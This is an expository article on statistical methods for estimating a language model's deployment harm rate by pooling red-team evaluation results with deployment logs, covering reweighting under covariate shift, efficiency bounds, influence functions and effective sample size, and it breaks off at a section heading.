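# Estimating AI harm rates from evaluations and deployment logs together: efficiency bounds and effective sample size under covariate shift

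## What is a deployment harm rate, and what do evaluations and logs each reveal about it?

The deployment harm rate of a language model is the share of its conversations with users in which the model produces a defined harm, such as abuse aimed at a particular person or instructions for fraud. Developers learn about this rate from evaluations and deployment logs. In evaluations, which they run before release, testers choose prompts, and a person or a second model grades each of the model's responses as harmful or harmless. Many of the prompts come from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. After release, developers also have deployment logs, which record what users asked and what the model replied.

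Harm in ordinary use is rare, so anyone who grades deployment logs reads thousands of harmless conversations for every harmful one. Evaluations produce hundreds of failures, but on prompts that few users would ever send. Pooling the two sources is attractive, and statisticians have a well-developed theory of when it works. Applying that theory requires some definitions, starting with the unit of counting, which can change the harm rate by a factor of several.

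### Responses, conversations and users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of its chatbot's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. For unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These percentages describe what users wrote, not failures by the model. Harm rates would show the same gap between users and messages, because one qualifying message in a week is enough to count a user as affected.

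Converting a harm rate per response into a rate per conversation requires data on how harmful responses cluster. If 25 in every 100,000 responses were harmful, and harms occurred independently, about 250 in every 100,000 ten-response conversations would contain at least one harm. Harmful responses probably cluster in a few bad conversations, which would make the rate per conversation lower.

The unit in which a harm rate is stated may not show how the responses were sampled. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled user messages uniformly and graded only the response that followed, so a conversation with forty user messages had forty chances of entering the sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, describes a uniform sample of conversations,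 each with its final response regenerated, but forecasts about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 "conversation turns". The two sampling rules estimate different quantities unless the chance of harm depends on neither the length of the conversation nor how late in it the response comes.

In what follows the unit is a conversation, and each conversation contributes one context and one verdict.

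### The harm rate as an average

The context, written X, is whatever the developer has recorded about a conversation before the model responds: its topic, language and length, say, and whether the model has access to tools. The conditional harm rate m(x) is the probability of harm in context x. If p_D(x) is the share of deployment conversations that have context x, then the deployment harm rate is

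θ = Σ p_D(x) m(x),

where the sum runs over all contexts. Users largely determine the first factor and the model the second. It follows that θ can rise while the model stays exactly as it was, simply because more people start to bring it dangerous requests.

One reason to treat m(x) as a probability, even though a given response is either harmful or not, is that language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always took the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. A single graded response is therefore one random draw in which one outcome can be much more likely than the other.

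The other reason is wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A recorded context such as "short, in English, about fraud" covers many wordings, and m(x) averages over all of them. It therefore matters a good deal whether testers and users word their requests alike within such a context.

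### Why the failure rate on a red-team set is something else

Suppose testers write 100 prompts that ask for help with a scam, and the model complies with 10 of them, a failure rate of 10%. If the testers add 100 requests for recipes, which the model answers harmlessly, the failure rate drops to 5% even though the model has not changed. The failure rate therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts the testers choose.

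To estimate harm in deployment from the test, we need to know how often users ask for help with a scam. If one conversation in 1,000 includes such a request, and the model complies as often as it did in the test, these requests add 10 harms per 100,000 conversations to θ.

Failure rates on evaluation prompts can differ widely from those in deployment. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are production prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared failure rates on these prompts with the rates they measured in real traffic. The table below gives some of these pairs for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026 (the ratios are computed from the two columns before them).

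| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Production rate per 100,000 responses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratios differ by a factor of twenty even among the categories with some test failures, so a developer can't estimate production rates by dividing every test result by the same constant. The categories also rank differently in testing and production. The model failed on violence prompts two and a half times as often as on sexual-content prompts, yet in production sexual-content violations were eight times as common as violence violations. The category in the last row had a 0.0% failure rate in testing but a production rate well above zero. A test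 set built from past failures can miss new kinds of failure.

Even when two models are tested on the same prompts, the one that fails more often can have the lower failure rate in production. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on violent-wrongdoing prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent average production traffic, and that the results of its tests for users under 18 do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in typical use. Such prompts are meant to find weaknesses and to distinguish models on hard cases. A 21% failure rate is more useful for that purpose than a rate of 63 in 100,000, but it does not estimate how often the model fails in deployment.

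### What the developer can observe, and when

Before release, a developer has n_E graded evaluation prompts. Each consists of a context and a verdict on the new model, and the contexts follow a distribution p_E that the testers chose.

The developer usually also has the traffic of an earlier model. The verdicts in that traffic concern the earlier model, so they are of little direct use, but the contexts are valuable. They show what users ask for, which is to say they supply an estimate of p_D. (OpenAI goes a step further and has the new model answer these old conversations afresh.)

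The accuracy of the p_D estimate depends on how closely future users resemble past ones. Williams and colleagues note that new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal patterns, among other things, can change the mix. Their sample also excluded business accounts, programming traffic, conversations with file attachments and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, so their reported rates apply only to the rest. A developer who wants θ for the whole service has to assume that the missing parts are similar, or measure them separately.

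After release, the developer has N logs of the new model itself and grades n_L of them. n_L can be large when a model does the grading. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues drew on about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. But automated graders make mistakes, and when a harm is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false positives than there are real cases. Experts grade far fewer responses. In OpenAI's mental-health work, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed a little over 1,800.

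If the developer grades only a random sample of the logs, the share of harms among them still estimates θ, though less precisely, and the ungraded logs still provide information about p_D. Conversations graded because a filter flagged them or a user complained are a selected set and, like red-team prompts, do not represent deployment as a whole.

A random sample of logs will usually miss very rare harms. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of 100,000 logs has a 99% chance of containing no instance of it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a similar limit for replayed traffic, which in its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For harms this rare, nearly all the evidence comes from prompts that testers design to elicit them.

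### An example with two contexts

A simple invented case makes the quantities concrete. There are only two contexts, ordinary and sensitive. Ordinary conversations make up 99% of deployment and end in harm 5 times in 100,000. Sensitive conversations make up the remaining 1% and end in harm 2% of the time. So

θ = 0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002495,

or 24.95 harms per 100,000 conversations. That is a realistic size: in the table above, the production rates for GPT-5.4 run from 3.7 to 110.2 per 100,000 responses. Sensitive conversations account for 20 of the 24.95, about four fifths of all harm, although they are one conversation in a hundred.

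The developer has 100,000 graded logs and 10,000 graded evaluation prompts. Testers wanted failures to study, so 80% of the prompts are sensitive and 20% ordinary. The last two columns below give the expected number of harms.

| Context | Share of deployment | Share of evaluation | Harm rate | Harms in 100,000 logs | Harms in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 20% | 0.005% | 4.95 | 0.1 |
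| Sensitive | 1% | 80% | 2% | 20 | 160 |

The raw failure rate in the evaluation is 160.1 out of 10,000, or about 1.6%, which is roughly 64 times θ. The entire difference comes from the mix, since the model behaves identically in both columns.

Correcting the mix requires the density ratio, w(x) = p_D(x)/p_E(x), which measures how many times as common a context is in deployment as in the evaluation set. It is 0.99/0.20 = 4.95 for ordinary contexts and 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125 for sensitive ones. Each failure in the evaluation then counts as w(x) failures. The 160 sensitive failures count as 160 × 0.0125 = 2, and the expected 0.1 ordinary failures count as 0.1 × 4.95 = 0.495. Dividing the total, 2.495, by the 10,000 prompts gives 24.95 per 100,000, which is θ.

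The calculation works in general because p_E(x) w(x) = p_D(x), so multiplying by the ratio turns an average over the testers' mix into an average over the users' mix. It needs only the contexts, not graded logs, so a developer could do it before release by taking p_D from the earlier model's traffic. But the forecast will be out of date if the traffic has changed. For example, if the sensitive share grows from 1% to 1.5% after release, the true θ becomes 34.9 per 100,000, which is 40% above the forecast.

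### The assumptions behind reweighting

Reweighting recovered θ because the harm rate within each context was the same in the test as in use. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of contexts differs between two populations but the probability of the outcome given the context does not. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes it as the result of sampling observations by their features, in proportions that don't match the target population. In the example, sensitive contexts make up 80% of the test and 1% of use, and their harm rate is 2% in both.

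In *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023) write the condition as an independence: given the context, the outcome is independent of the population an observation came from. Without some condition of this kind, the outside population may differ arbitrarily from the target, so its data are uninformative and the natural estimate is the plain average over the target sample. Here, that average is the share of harms among randomly graded logs. It requires no assumption about testers, whereas the evaluation grades help estimate θ only to the extent that such an assumption holds.

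The condition fails under conditional shift, when the harm rate within the same recorded context differs between evaluation and deployment. Suppose sensitive test prompts fail 4% of the time because testers are more persistent than users, while real sensitive conversations still fail 2% of the time. Reweighting then gives 4.95 + 40 = 44.95 per 100,000, which is 80% too high. A larger evaluation set would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting the error. Terms vary, and *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) uses "posterior drift" for a milder version, in which the harm probabilities in evaluation and deployment may differ but rise and fall together.

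Which situation applies depends heavily on how testers pick their prompts. Picking by topic changes the mix of topics. Keeping prompts that an earlier model failed, as OpenAI does for its challenging prompts, probably also changes the harm rate within each topic, unless the recorded features capture what made those prompts hard. The rate within a topic can also differ between evaluation and deployment because OpenAI runs these evaluations without the system-level safeguards used in production, so a response that fails the test might never have reached a user.

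Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that the contexts found in deployment must also occur in the evaluation set. If the testers had used only sensitive prompts, the density ratio for ordinary contexts would be 0.99 divided by zero. The reweighted estimate would be 20 per 100,000, and nothing in the evaluation data would show that it was 4.95 too low. Thin overlap is nearly as bad, because if only 1% of the prompts were ordinary, the ratio would be 99, and a single ordinary failure among the 10,000 prompts would add 990 per 100,000 to the estimate, about forty times the true rate.

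### Variance, and where each source is strong

The estimate in that last case is unbiased. It would average θ over many repetitions, but any one estimate could be far off, and variance measures this scatter. A single verdict in context x has variance v(x) = m(x)(1 − m(x)), which is 0.00005 in ordinary contexts and 0.0196 in sensitive ones. An estimate also has a variance, because a different sample would have produced a different figure. Its square root, the standard error, is easier to read because it has the same units as the estimate. The share of harms in 100,000 random logs has variance θ(1 − θ)/100,000, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so its standard error is about 5 per 100,000. If the true rate is 24.95 per 100,000, a developer should not be surprised by an estimate anywhere from 15 to 35 per 100,000.

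The reweighted evaluation's estimate averages 24.95 per 100,000, but a single estimate will hardly ever be close to that. About nine times in ten, the 2,000 ordinary prompts will produce no failures, and the estimate will be near 20. Most of the rest of the time, they will produce one failure, which carries a weight of 4.95 and raises the estimate to about 70.

The evaluation compares more favourably with the logs when each context is considered separately. In sensitive contexts, where the harm rate is 2%, the evaluation has 8,000 verdicts and the logs have 1,000, giving standard errors of 0.16 and 0.44 percentage points respectively. In ordinary contexts the logs are more precise, with 99,000 verdicts against 2,000 and a standard error of 2.2 per 100,000 against 15.8.

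## How precise can an estimate from the pooled data be?

In the example with two contexts, the evaluation gives the more precise harm rate for the sensitive context, and the logs give the more precise rate for the ordinary one. A simple way to use both sources is to pool their verdicts within each context, compute one harm rate per context, and average the rates, weighting each by its context's share of deployment. Pooling gives the developer 9,000 sensitive verdicts, of which 8,000 come from the evaluation, and 101,000 ordinary ones, nearly all from the logs. The standard error of the pooled estimate is 2.7 per 100,000, compared with 5.0 for the logs alone.

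An efficiency bound is the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples under the stated assumptions. Under covariate shift, simple pooling within contexts already reaches this bound, so a cleverer method could not improve on 2.7 with these data. The proof uses influence functions, which can be explained using only averages and variances.

### Influence functions

The verdict Y is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. If the developer grades all N logs, the deployment-only estimate is the average of Y, and each log contributes (Y − θ)/N to its error. With θ at 24.95 per 100,000 and N at 100,000, a harmful conversation raises the estimate by almost 1 per 100,000, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.00025 per 100,000. Y − θ is the influence function of this estimator. Its mean is zero, and its variance divided by N is the variance of the estimate.

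In large samples, nearly all useful estimators behave like a plain average, though most are more complicated. *Efficient Estimation under Data Fusion* (Li and Luedtke, 2021) gives the standard definition. An estimator is asymptotically linear if its error equals the average, over the n observations, of some function D with mean zero and finite variance, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n. D is called the influence function, and in large samples the estimate follows a normal distribution with variance Var(D)/n. We can therefore compare two such estimators by comparing the variances of their influence functions.

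The pooled estimator in the example has a different influence function from the deployment-only estimator. It gives every sensitive verdict the same weight, whether from a log or a test. One more sensitive failure raises the pooled estimate by 0.01/9,000, or 0.11 per 100,000, and one more ordinary failure raises it by 0.98 per 100,000. Sensitive failures cause most of the uncertainty in the deployment-only estimate, because their number varies by chance and each one raises that estimate by 1 per 100,000. The pooled estimate uses nine times as many sensitive failures and gives each a ninth of the weight, so the chance variation largely averages out.

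### What the bound rules out

The bound applies only to regular estimators. This excludes an estimator that reports 25 per 100,000 whatever the data show, which would have no variance. Roughly, an estimator is regular if its error keeps the same distribution when the true rate θ changes by an amount too small for the data to detect reliably. The constant estimate is not regular, because any change in θ changes its error by the same amount. *Towards a Unified Theory for Semiparametric Data Fusion with Individual-Level Data* (Graham, Carone and Rotnitzky, 2024) gives the technical definition.

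The bound depends on what the developer assumes about how evaluations relate to deployment. If the developer assumes nothing, all regular, asymptotically linear estimators share a single influence function, as Qiu and colleagues note. When every log is graded, this is the influence function of the observed share of harmful logs, so no such estimator can improve on that share.

Covariate shift gives the developer a choice. Within context x the developer can now estimate the harm rate from the logs, from the evaluation, or from any mixture that gives weight a to the evaluation and 1 − a to the logs. All of these aim at the same m(x). On average the context has n_L p_D(x) graded logs and n_E p_E(x) evaluation prompts, so the mixture has variance

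(1 − a)² v(x) / (n_L p_D(x)) + a² v(x) / (n_E p_E(x)).

The variance is smallest when a equals the evaluation's share of the graded observations in that context, which is

π(x) = n_E p_E(x) / (n_L p_D(x) + n_E p_E(x)).

In the example, π is 8/9 for sensitive contexts and about 2% for ordinary ones. Using these weights amounts to pooling the verdicts and ignoring where they came from.

The general theory does the same thing more abstractly. Each valid estimator has an influence function, and the stated assumptions determine the directions in which the data distribution can vary. Projecting any valid influence function onto those directions removes noise unrelated to θ and gives the efficient influence function. The variance of this function is the efficiency bound.

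### Two kinds of uncertainty

The developer doesn't know exactly how often each context occurs in deployment, nor exactly how often the model causes harm within each. The bound has one term for each kind of uncertainty:

variance = Var_D{m(X)}/N + E_D[ v(X) p_D(X) / (n_L p_D(X) + n_E p_E(X)) ].

The subscript D means that X follows the deployment distribution. The first term measures uncertainty about the mix of contexts in deployment. It depends on N because every log records a context, graded or not. Evaluation prompts can't reduce this uncertainty because testers chose the contexts of those prompts. The second term measures uncertainty about harm within contexts, and its denominator is the number of verdicts available in each context.

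The next table splits the variance in the example. In the first and third columns of figures, all 100,000 logs are graded. In the middle column, the verdicts come only from the evaluation, and the logs supply only contexts. The unit is the square of one harm per 100,000 conversations, so the square root of each total is a standard error in harms per 100,000 conversations. Figures are rounded.

| Source of variance | Logs alone | Evaluation verdicts, log contexts | Pooled |
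|---|---|---|---|
| Which contexts occur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Harm in ordinary contexts | 4.95 | 245.01 | 4.85 |
| Harm in sensitive contexts | 19.60 | 2.45 | 2.18 |
| Total | 24.94 | 247.86 | 7.42 |
| Standard error | 5.0 | 15.7 | 2.7 |

Each source has one large entry, and pooling removes both. The evaluation alone is a third as precise as the logs, but adding it to the logs gives an estimate with nearly half the standard error of the logs alone.

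Uncertainty about the mix accounts for only 1.6% of the deployment-only variance here, and its share will usually be small for a rare harm. If a model fails in 2% of sensitive conversations, most of the variance in the verdict remains even once the context is known. An exception would be a known trick that defeats the model 90% of the time. Suppose such a trick, used in about 22 of every 100,000 conversations, caused the same 20 harms per 100,000 that sensitive conversations cause in the example. The first term would then be about 18 rather than 0.39. Even if testers measured the 90% exactly, the standard error would not fall below 4.2 per 100,000, because the developer would still be unsure how often users try the trick. A million ungraded logs would lower that floor to 1.3 per 100,000, provided that the recorded context shows whether a user tried the trick.

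In the original example, ungraded logs add little precision. If the developer grades 10,000 logs and discards the other 90,000, the standard error from logs alone is 15.8 per 100,000. Keeping the contexts of those 90,000 lowers it only to 15.7. Adding the evaluation's 10,000 verdicts lowers it to 6.6.

### Deriving the bound

Li and Luedtke's framework covers any number of data sources, each of which matches the target population in some respects and not in others. The analyst breaks an observation into parts that arise in order, here the context and then the verdict. For each part, the analyst lists the sources in which it has the same distribution as in the target, given the parts before it. Li and Luedtke call these lists fusion sets. In the problem of harm rates they look like this:

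| Source | Number | Context mix matches deployment? | Harm rate within a context matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded logs | n_L | Yes | Yes |
| Ungraded logs | N − n_L | Yes | No verdicts |
| Evaluation prompts | n_E | No | Yes, under covariate shift |

One of Li and Luedtke's worked examples has this structure. The goal is to estimate the average reward of a new policy from data gathered under old ones. Some sources can supply outcomes under a shifted mix of covariates, and others can supply only covariates.

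Their Theorem 2 turns an influence function for the ideal case, a random sample from the target with everything observed, into one for the fused data. In the ideal case the influence function is Y − θ. It splits into two pieces,

Y − θ = [m(X) − θ] + [Y − m(X)],

where the first depends only on the context and the second is the surprise in the verdict once the context is known. The theorem assigns each piece to the sources in its fusion set, divides by the share of all observations that those sources supply, and multiplies by a density ratio that corrects their mix of contexts. The logs already have the right mix, so the ratio for the first piece is 1. The second piece uses all graded observations, and its ratio compares deployment with the blend of logs and prompts. With n = N + n_E observations in total, the result is

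D = (n/N) [m(X) − θ] for every log, plus n p_D(X) / (n_L p_D(X) + n_E p_E(X)) × [Y − m(X)] for every graded observation.

An ungraded log contributes only the first piece, an evaluation prompt only the second, and a graded log both.

The variance of the estimate is the variance of the average of D. In the first piece of D, each of the N logs adds [m(X) − θ]/N to the error, which gives a variance of Var_D{m(X)}/N. For the second piece, let k(x) = n_L p_D(x) + n_E p_E(x) be the expected number of verdicts in context x. Each verdict there adds (p_D(x)/k(x)) [Y − m(x)] to the error, with variance p_D(x)² v(x)/k(x)². The k(x) verdicts together contribute a variance of p_D(x)² v(x)/k(x), and summing over contexts gives E_D[v(X) p_D(X)/k(X)]. The two pieces are uncorrelated because Y − m(x) averages zero in every context, so their variances add up to the formula.

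This shows that an estimator with this influence function has the stated variance. Li and Luedtke's Corollary 1, which carries out the projection described above, implies that no regular estimator has a smaller variance. If the analyst places no restriction on the shape of m(x) or p_D(x), the projection leaves the D of Theorem 2 unchanged, so D is already efficient. If a developer assumed more, for instance that the harm rate rises along a known curve with the length of the conversation, the variance bound would be smaller, but a false assumption could bias the estimate.

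Two of the theorem's assumptions cause little trouble when the outcome is a verdict of harm or no harm. The first is that the source of each observation is random, whereas a developer decides how many prompts to write. Li and Luedtke explain that the results also hold for fixed sample sizes if every source keeps a positive share of the data as the total grows, and their simulations gave almost identical results either way. The second is that the whole distribution of the outcome within a context is the same across sources, although they conjecture that matching averages often suffice. For a verdict of harm or no harm, matching averages already means matching distributions, because a single probability determines the whole distribution. The two requirements would differ if graders scored severity from 1 to 10.

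### No graded logs, and all logs graded

Before release, n_L is zero. The developer has contexts from an earlier model's traffic and verdicts from the evaluation. The second term becomes

E_D[v(X) p_D(X) / (n_E p_E(X))] = E_D[w(X) v(X)] / n_E,

so a context counts against precision in proportion to its density ratio w(x). In the example the ordinary contexts have w = 4.95, and they account for nearly all of the variance of 247.86.

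After release, a developer with a cheap enough grader can grade everything, so that n_L = N. The fraction p_D(x)/(N p_D(x) + n_E p_E(x)) then equals (1 − π(x))/N, and the variance is

Var_D{m(X)}/N + E_D[v(X)]/N − E_D[π(X) v(X)]/N.

The first two terms add up to θ(1 − θ)/N, the variance of the deployment-only estimate. Pooling therefore lowers the variance by exactly E_D[π(X) v(X)]/N.

Qiu and colleagues derive the same case by way of a function g(x), the probability that a pooled observation with features x comes from the target population. In the present notation g is 1 − π. They give the proportional gain in precision as a ratio of averages over the pooled data, with g(1 − g)v on top and g v + g(m − θ)² below. Averaging g times any quantity over the pooled data gives the deployment average of that quantity, multiplied by the share of the pool that comes from deployment. That share cancels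 from the ratio, which leaves

E_D[π(X) v(X)] / (θ(1 − θ)),

in agreement with the reduction above.

### How much pooling gains

When a harm is rare in every context, m(x) is small, so v(x) is close to m(x) and θ(1 − θ) is close to θ. The proportional reduction in variance is then roughly E_D[π(X) m(X)]/θ, which is the average of π over the deployment conversations that end in harm. The developer can therefore judge the gain from pooling by asking what share of the graded data in a typical harmful conversation's context comes from the evaluation. In the example, 20 of every 24.95 harms arise where π is 0.89 and the rest where it is 0.02, so the average is 72%. The exact reduction is 70%.

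So a difference in mix between testing and use isn't bad in itself. The table below varies the mix of the 10,000 prompts and keeps the rest of the example fixed. Its entries are standard errors per 100,000. The standard error from the logs alone is 5.0.

| Sensitive share of prompts | Evaluation verdicts, log contexts | Pooled with 100,000 graded logs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no estimate possible | 4.9 |
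| 1%, as in deployment | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 15.7 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 70.0 | 2.7 |
| 100% | no estimate possible | 2.7 |

An evaluation that copies the deployment mix adds little precision here, because it only adds the equivalent of 10,000 logs to the existing 100,000. Used alone, the testers' 80% mix is no better or worse than that evaluation, but pooled with the logs it helps more because it supplies verdicts where harm happens and logs are scarce. The gain would almost vanish if the testers wrote only ordinary prompts, and it would be exactly zero if they wrote only prompts from contexts that never occur in deployment.

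The pooled bound never exceeds the deployment-only variance, however far apart the two mixes are, because π(x) and v(x) are never negative. The same holds when the developer grades only some of the logs, because adding n_E p_E(x) to a denominator can't make it smaller. *Semiparametric Efficient Data Integration Using the Dual-Frame Sampling Framework* (2026) proves a matching inequality for surveys. It combines a probability sample, in which researchers know each person's chance of selection, with a source whose members entered by an unknown process. The efficient variance from both is at most the variance from the probability sample alone.

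The guarantee covers efficient estimators, and an inefficient one can easily do worse than the logs alone. Suppose the developer takes the simple average of the share of harms in the logs and the reweighted evaluation estimate. With the mix of contexts known, this average has a standard error of 8.3 per 100,000, which is larger than that of the logs alone. The best fixed weighting of the two overall figures gives the evaluation 9% of the weight and lowers the standard error to 4.8. To reach 2.7, the developer has to combine the sources within each context, because the evaluation should get most of the weight in one context and almost none in the other.

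Even then, 2.7 has to be used with some care, because the bound is a large-sample result and the pooled data contain only about five ordinary failures. With so few, the estimate's errors will be skewed, and a symmetric interval of two standard errors around it will be somewhat inaccurate.

### Contexts that the testers left out

In the first and last rows of the table, the testers omitted a context. How much this affects the estimate depends on whether the developer has graded logs.

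If the logs are graded, leaving a context out of the evaluation only forgoes the precision that testing it would have added. Where p_E(x) is zero, π(x) is also zero, and the context contributes as much to the variance as it would with no evaluation. If testers write only sensitive prompts, the logs still provide 99,000 verdicts for estimating the harm rate on ordinary prompts. The pooled standard error is slightly lower than with the 80% mix, because the 2,000 ordinary prompts in that mix added almost nothing to what the logs provided.

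Without graded logs, θ is not identified, so no amount of data of this kind would determine it. An infinitely large evaluation made up only of sensitive prompts would show that sensitive conversations contribute 20 harms per 100,000. The harm rate in ordinary conversations could still be anywhere from zero to one, so θ could be anywhere from 20 to 99,020 per 100,000. The developer can narrow that range only by assuming something about ordinary conversations, such as that they are no more dangerous than sensitive ones. That assumption may well be right, but evaluation data can't confirm it.

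Li and Luedtke require every source in a fusion set to cover all the contexts found in the target population, which would exclude an evaluation that misses any of them. Qiu and colleagues require only that the sources cover those contexts jointly, which is automatic when the pool includes graded data from the target. Their version suits a developer with logs, since no red team will think of every context. In both frameworks, prompts from contexts that users never produce cause no problem, because they receive a density ratio of zero.

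Graded logs also reduce the error when coverage is thin. If 99% of the evaluation prompts are sensitive, the standard error is 70 per 100,000 without graded logs and 2.7 per 100,000 with them. The error falls because the relevant density ratio then compares deployment with the evaluation prompts and graded logs combined. This ratio can't exceed (n_L + n_E)/n_L, which is 1.1 in the example.

### Verdicts that are sometimes wrong

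The formula treats every verdict as correct. A developer who grades 100,000 logs will almost certainly use an automated grader, which can err, and Li and Luedtke's framework doesn't cover that case. It requires all sources to fit a single ordering of the variables, such as context and then verdict. Graham and colleagues extend it to sources that fit different orderings, and one of their examples is an imperfect medical test. The target population has taken only the imperfect test. A separate validation study records both the test result and the true disease status, and the analyst assumes that the test's error rates, given the covariates, are the same in both groups. The analyst can then use those error rates and the frequency of positive results in the target population to calculate how common the disease is there.

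An automated grader can serve as the cheap test. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. With θ at 24.95 per 100,000, it would flag about 122 conversations in every 100,000, and about 100 of those would be false alarms. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate and dividing by 0.899 (the 90% detection rate minus the 0.1% false-alarm rate) recovers 24.95. But the false alarms add noise, so even if the developer knew both error rates exactly, the standard error from 100,000 logs would be 12.3 per 100,000 instead of 5.0. How close grading everything comes to the bound's precision therefore depends heavily on the grader's false-alarm rate.

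### Gains in a simulation and in two vaccine trials

Li and Luedtke tested their theory on simulated data with nine sources. They estimated the effect of receiving a treatment at all three time points rather than at none (treatment effects fall under the same theory as averages). One source, with 2,000 simulated people, matched the target population in every respect, and the others matched it only in part. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimator that used only the matching source had a variance of 0.170. Fusing some of the other sources lowered the variance to 0.154, and fusing all the eligible ones lowered it to 0.137, which is 19% less than with the matching source alone. The 95% confidence intervals remained reliable, containing the true effect 97% to 98% of the time.

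A 19% reduction is modest given that the number of people with a recorded outcome rose from 2,000 to 10,000. Poor overlap probably explains much of this. The added people's starting measurements centred on 3 and the target population's centred on 0, so many of the added people would have resembled few members of the target. An evaluation has the same problem when many of its prompts come from contexts that are rare in deployment.

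Stronger assumptions reduced the variance more than extra data did. When the researchers also assumed, correctly, that the outcome followed a linear formula with unknown coefficients, the variance fell to 0.101 without fusion and to 0.064 with all the sources. The fused estimates then had a bias of about 0.05, which is small compared with their standard error of 0.25.

Li and Luedtke's real data came from two trials of the same HIV vaccine: STEP, which ran at 34 sites on several continents, and Phambili, which ran at five sites in South Africa. Neither trial found that the vaccine prevented infection, but most vaccinated participants developed an immune response. Li and Luedtke estimated how three measures of that response varied with traits such as age, sex and body mass index. They had immune data on 979 people from STEP and only 93 from Phambili. To combine the data, they assumed that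 people with the same recorded traits respond alike in both trials, which is the same kind of assumption as covariate shift between evaluation and deployment.

Adding the STEP data reduced standard errors by more than 30% when Phambili was the target population, according to the paper's summary. For the response to one viral protein, Gag, the reductions for individual traits ranged from about 22% to 40%. When STEP was the target, adding 93 people from Phambili made little difference to most estimates, as expected from the formula, but the standard error of the coefficient for women fell from 0.53 to 0.40.

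Li and Luedtke tested whether responses differed between the two trials among people with the same recorded traits. They found no strong evidence of a difference, with p-values of 0.31, 0.46 and 0.98 for the three measures, but with only 93 people from one of the trials, the test could easily miss a real one. They describe the fused estimates as very close to the originals, though some moved noticeably. With Phambili as the target, the coefficient relating age to the response to another protein, Pol, rose from 0.03, with a standard error of 0.05, to 0.12. They advise analysts to choose which sources to fuse using outside knowledge rather than a test on the same data, because selecting sources by their results distorts the confidence intervals computed afterwards.

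## How many deployment conversations is an evaluation prompt worth?

The effective sample size of an estimate is the number of randomly drawn, graded deployment conversations that would give the same variance. It lets a developer compare an evaluation with grading more logs. In the example with two contexts, the best-known formula gives about 2,040 conversations for the 10,000 evaluation prompts, or a fifth of a conversation each. Under the variance bound, the prompts are worth about 10,060 graded conversations when used with ungraded logs, or about one each. Added to 100,000 graded logs, they raise the effective sample size to about 336,000, so each prompt adds nearly 24 conversations.

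The low figure depends on an assumption that is usually false for rare harms. The other two figures are correct, and they differ because the same prompts remove different uncertainties depending on whether the developer has already graded logs.

### The Kish formula

Suppose an analyst takes a weighted average of n independent verdicts, with fixed weights w₁ to wₙ, and every verdict has the same variance σ². The weighted average has variance

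σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)².

A plain average of k verdicts has variance σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

which is the Kish effective sample size, after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to dominate. In the example, 2,000 ordinary prompts have a weight of 4.95 and 8,000 sensitive ones have a weight of 0.0125. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 49,006, so k is about 2,040. Nearly all of the 49,006 comes from the ordinary prompts.

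The formula also measures how far apart the two mixes of contexts are. The density ratio w(x) averages 1 over the evaluation set, so the average of its square is 1 plus its variance. That variance is the chi-square divergence,

χ² = Σ p_E(x) (w(x) − 1)² = Σ (p_D(x) − p_E(x))² / p_E(x),

which is zero when the two mixes match. Dividing the top and bottom of the Kish formula by n_E² then gives, for a large evaluation,

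k ≈ n_E / (1 + χ²).

Here χ² is about 3.9, and 10,000/4.9 is again about 2,040. The average density ratio over deployment conversations is also 1 + χ².

The worst-case error of reweighting depends on χ². Reweighting is a form of importance sampling, in which an analyst draws from one distribution to estimate averages under another. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review a proof that the mean squared error of the reweighted estimate is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n for every quantity between −1 and 1, where n is the number of draws. They also show that with far fewer than 1 + χ² draws, there is some such quantity whose estimate is probably badly wrong.

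An error guarantee that covers every quantity is of little use for one rare harm. In the example, it limits the root mean squared error to about 4,400 per 100,000, whereas the actual standard error is 15.7. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) proved a guarantee of this kind in *Importance Sampling* and noted that it is less useful for the error in a specific quantity.

### What the formula leaves out

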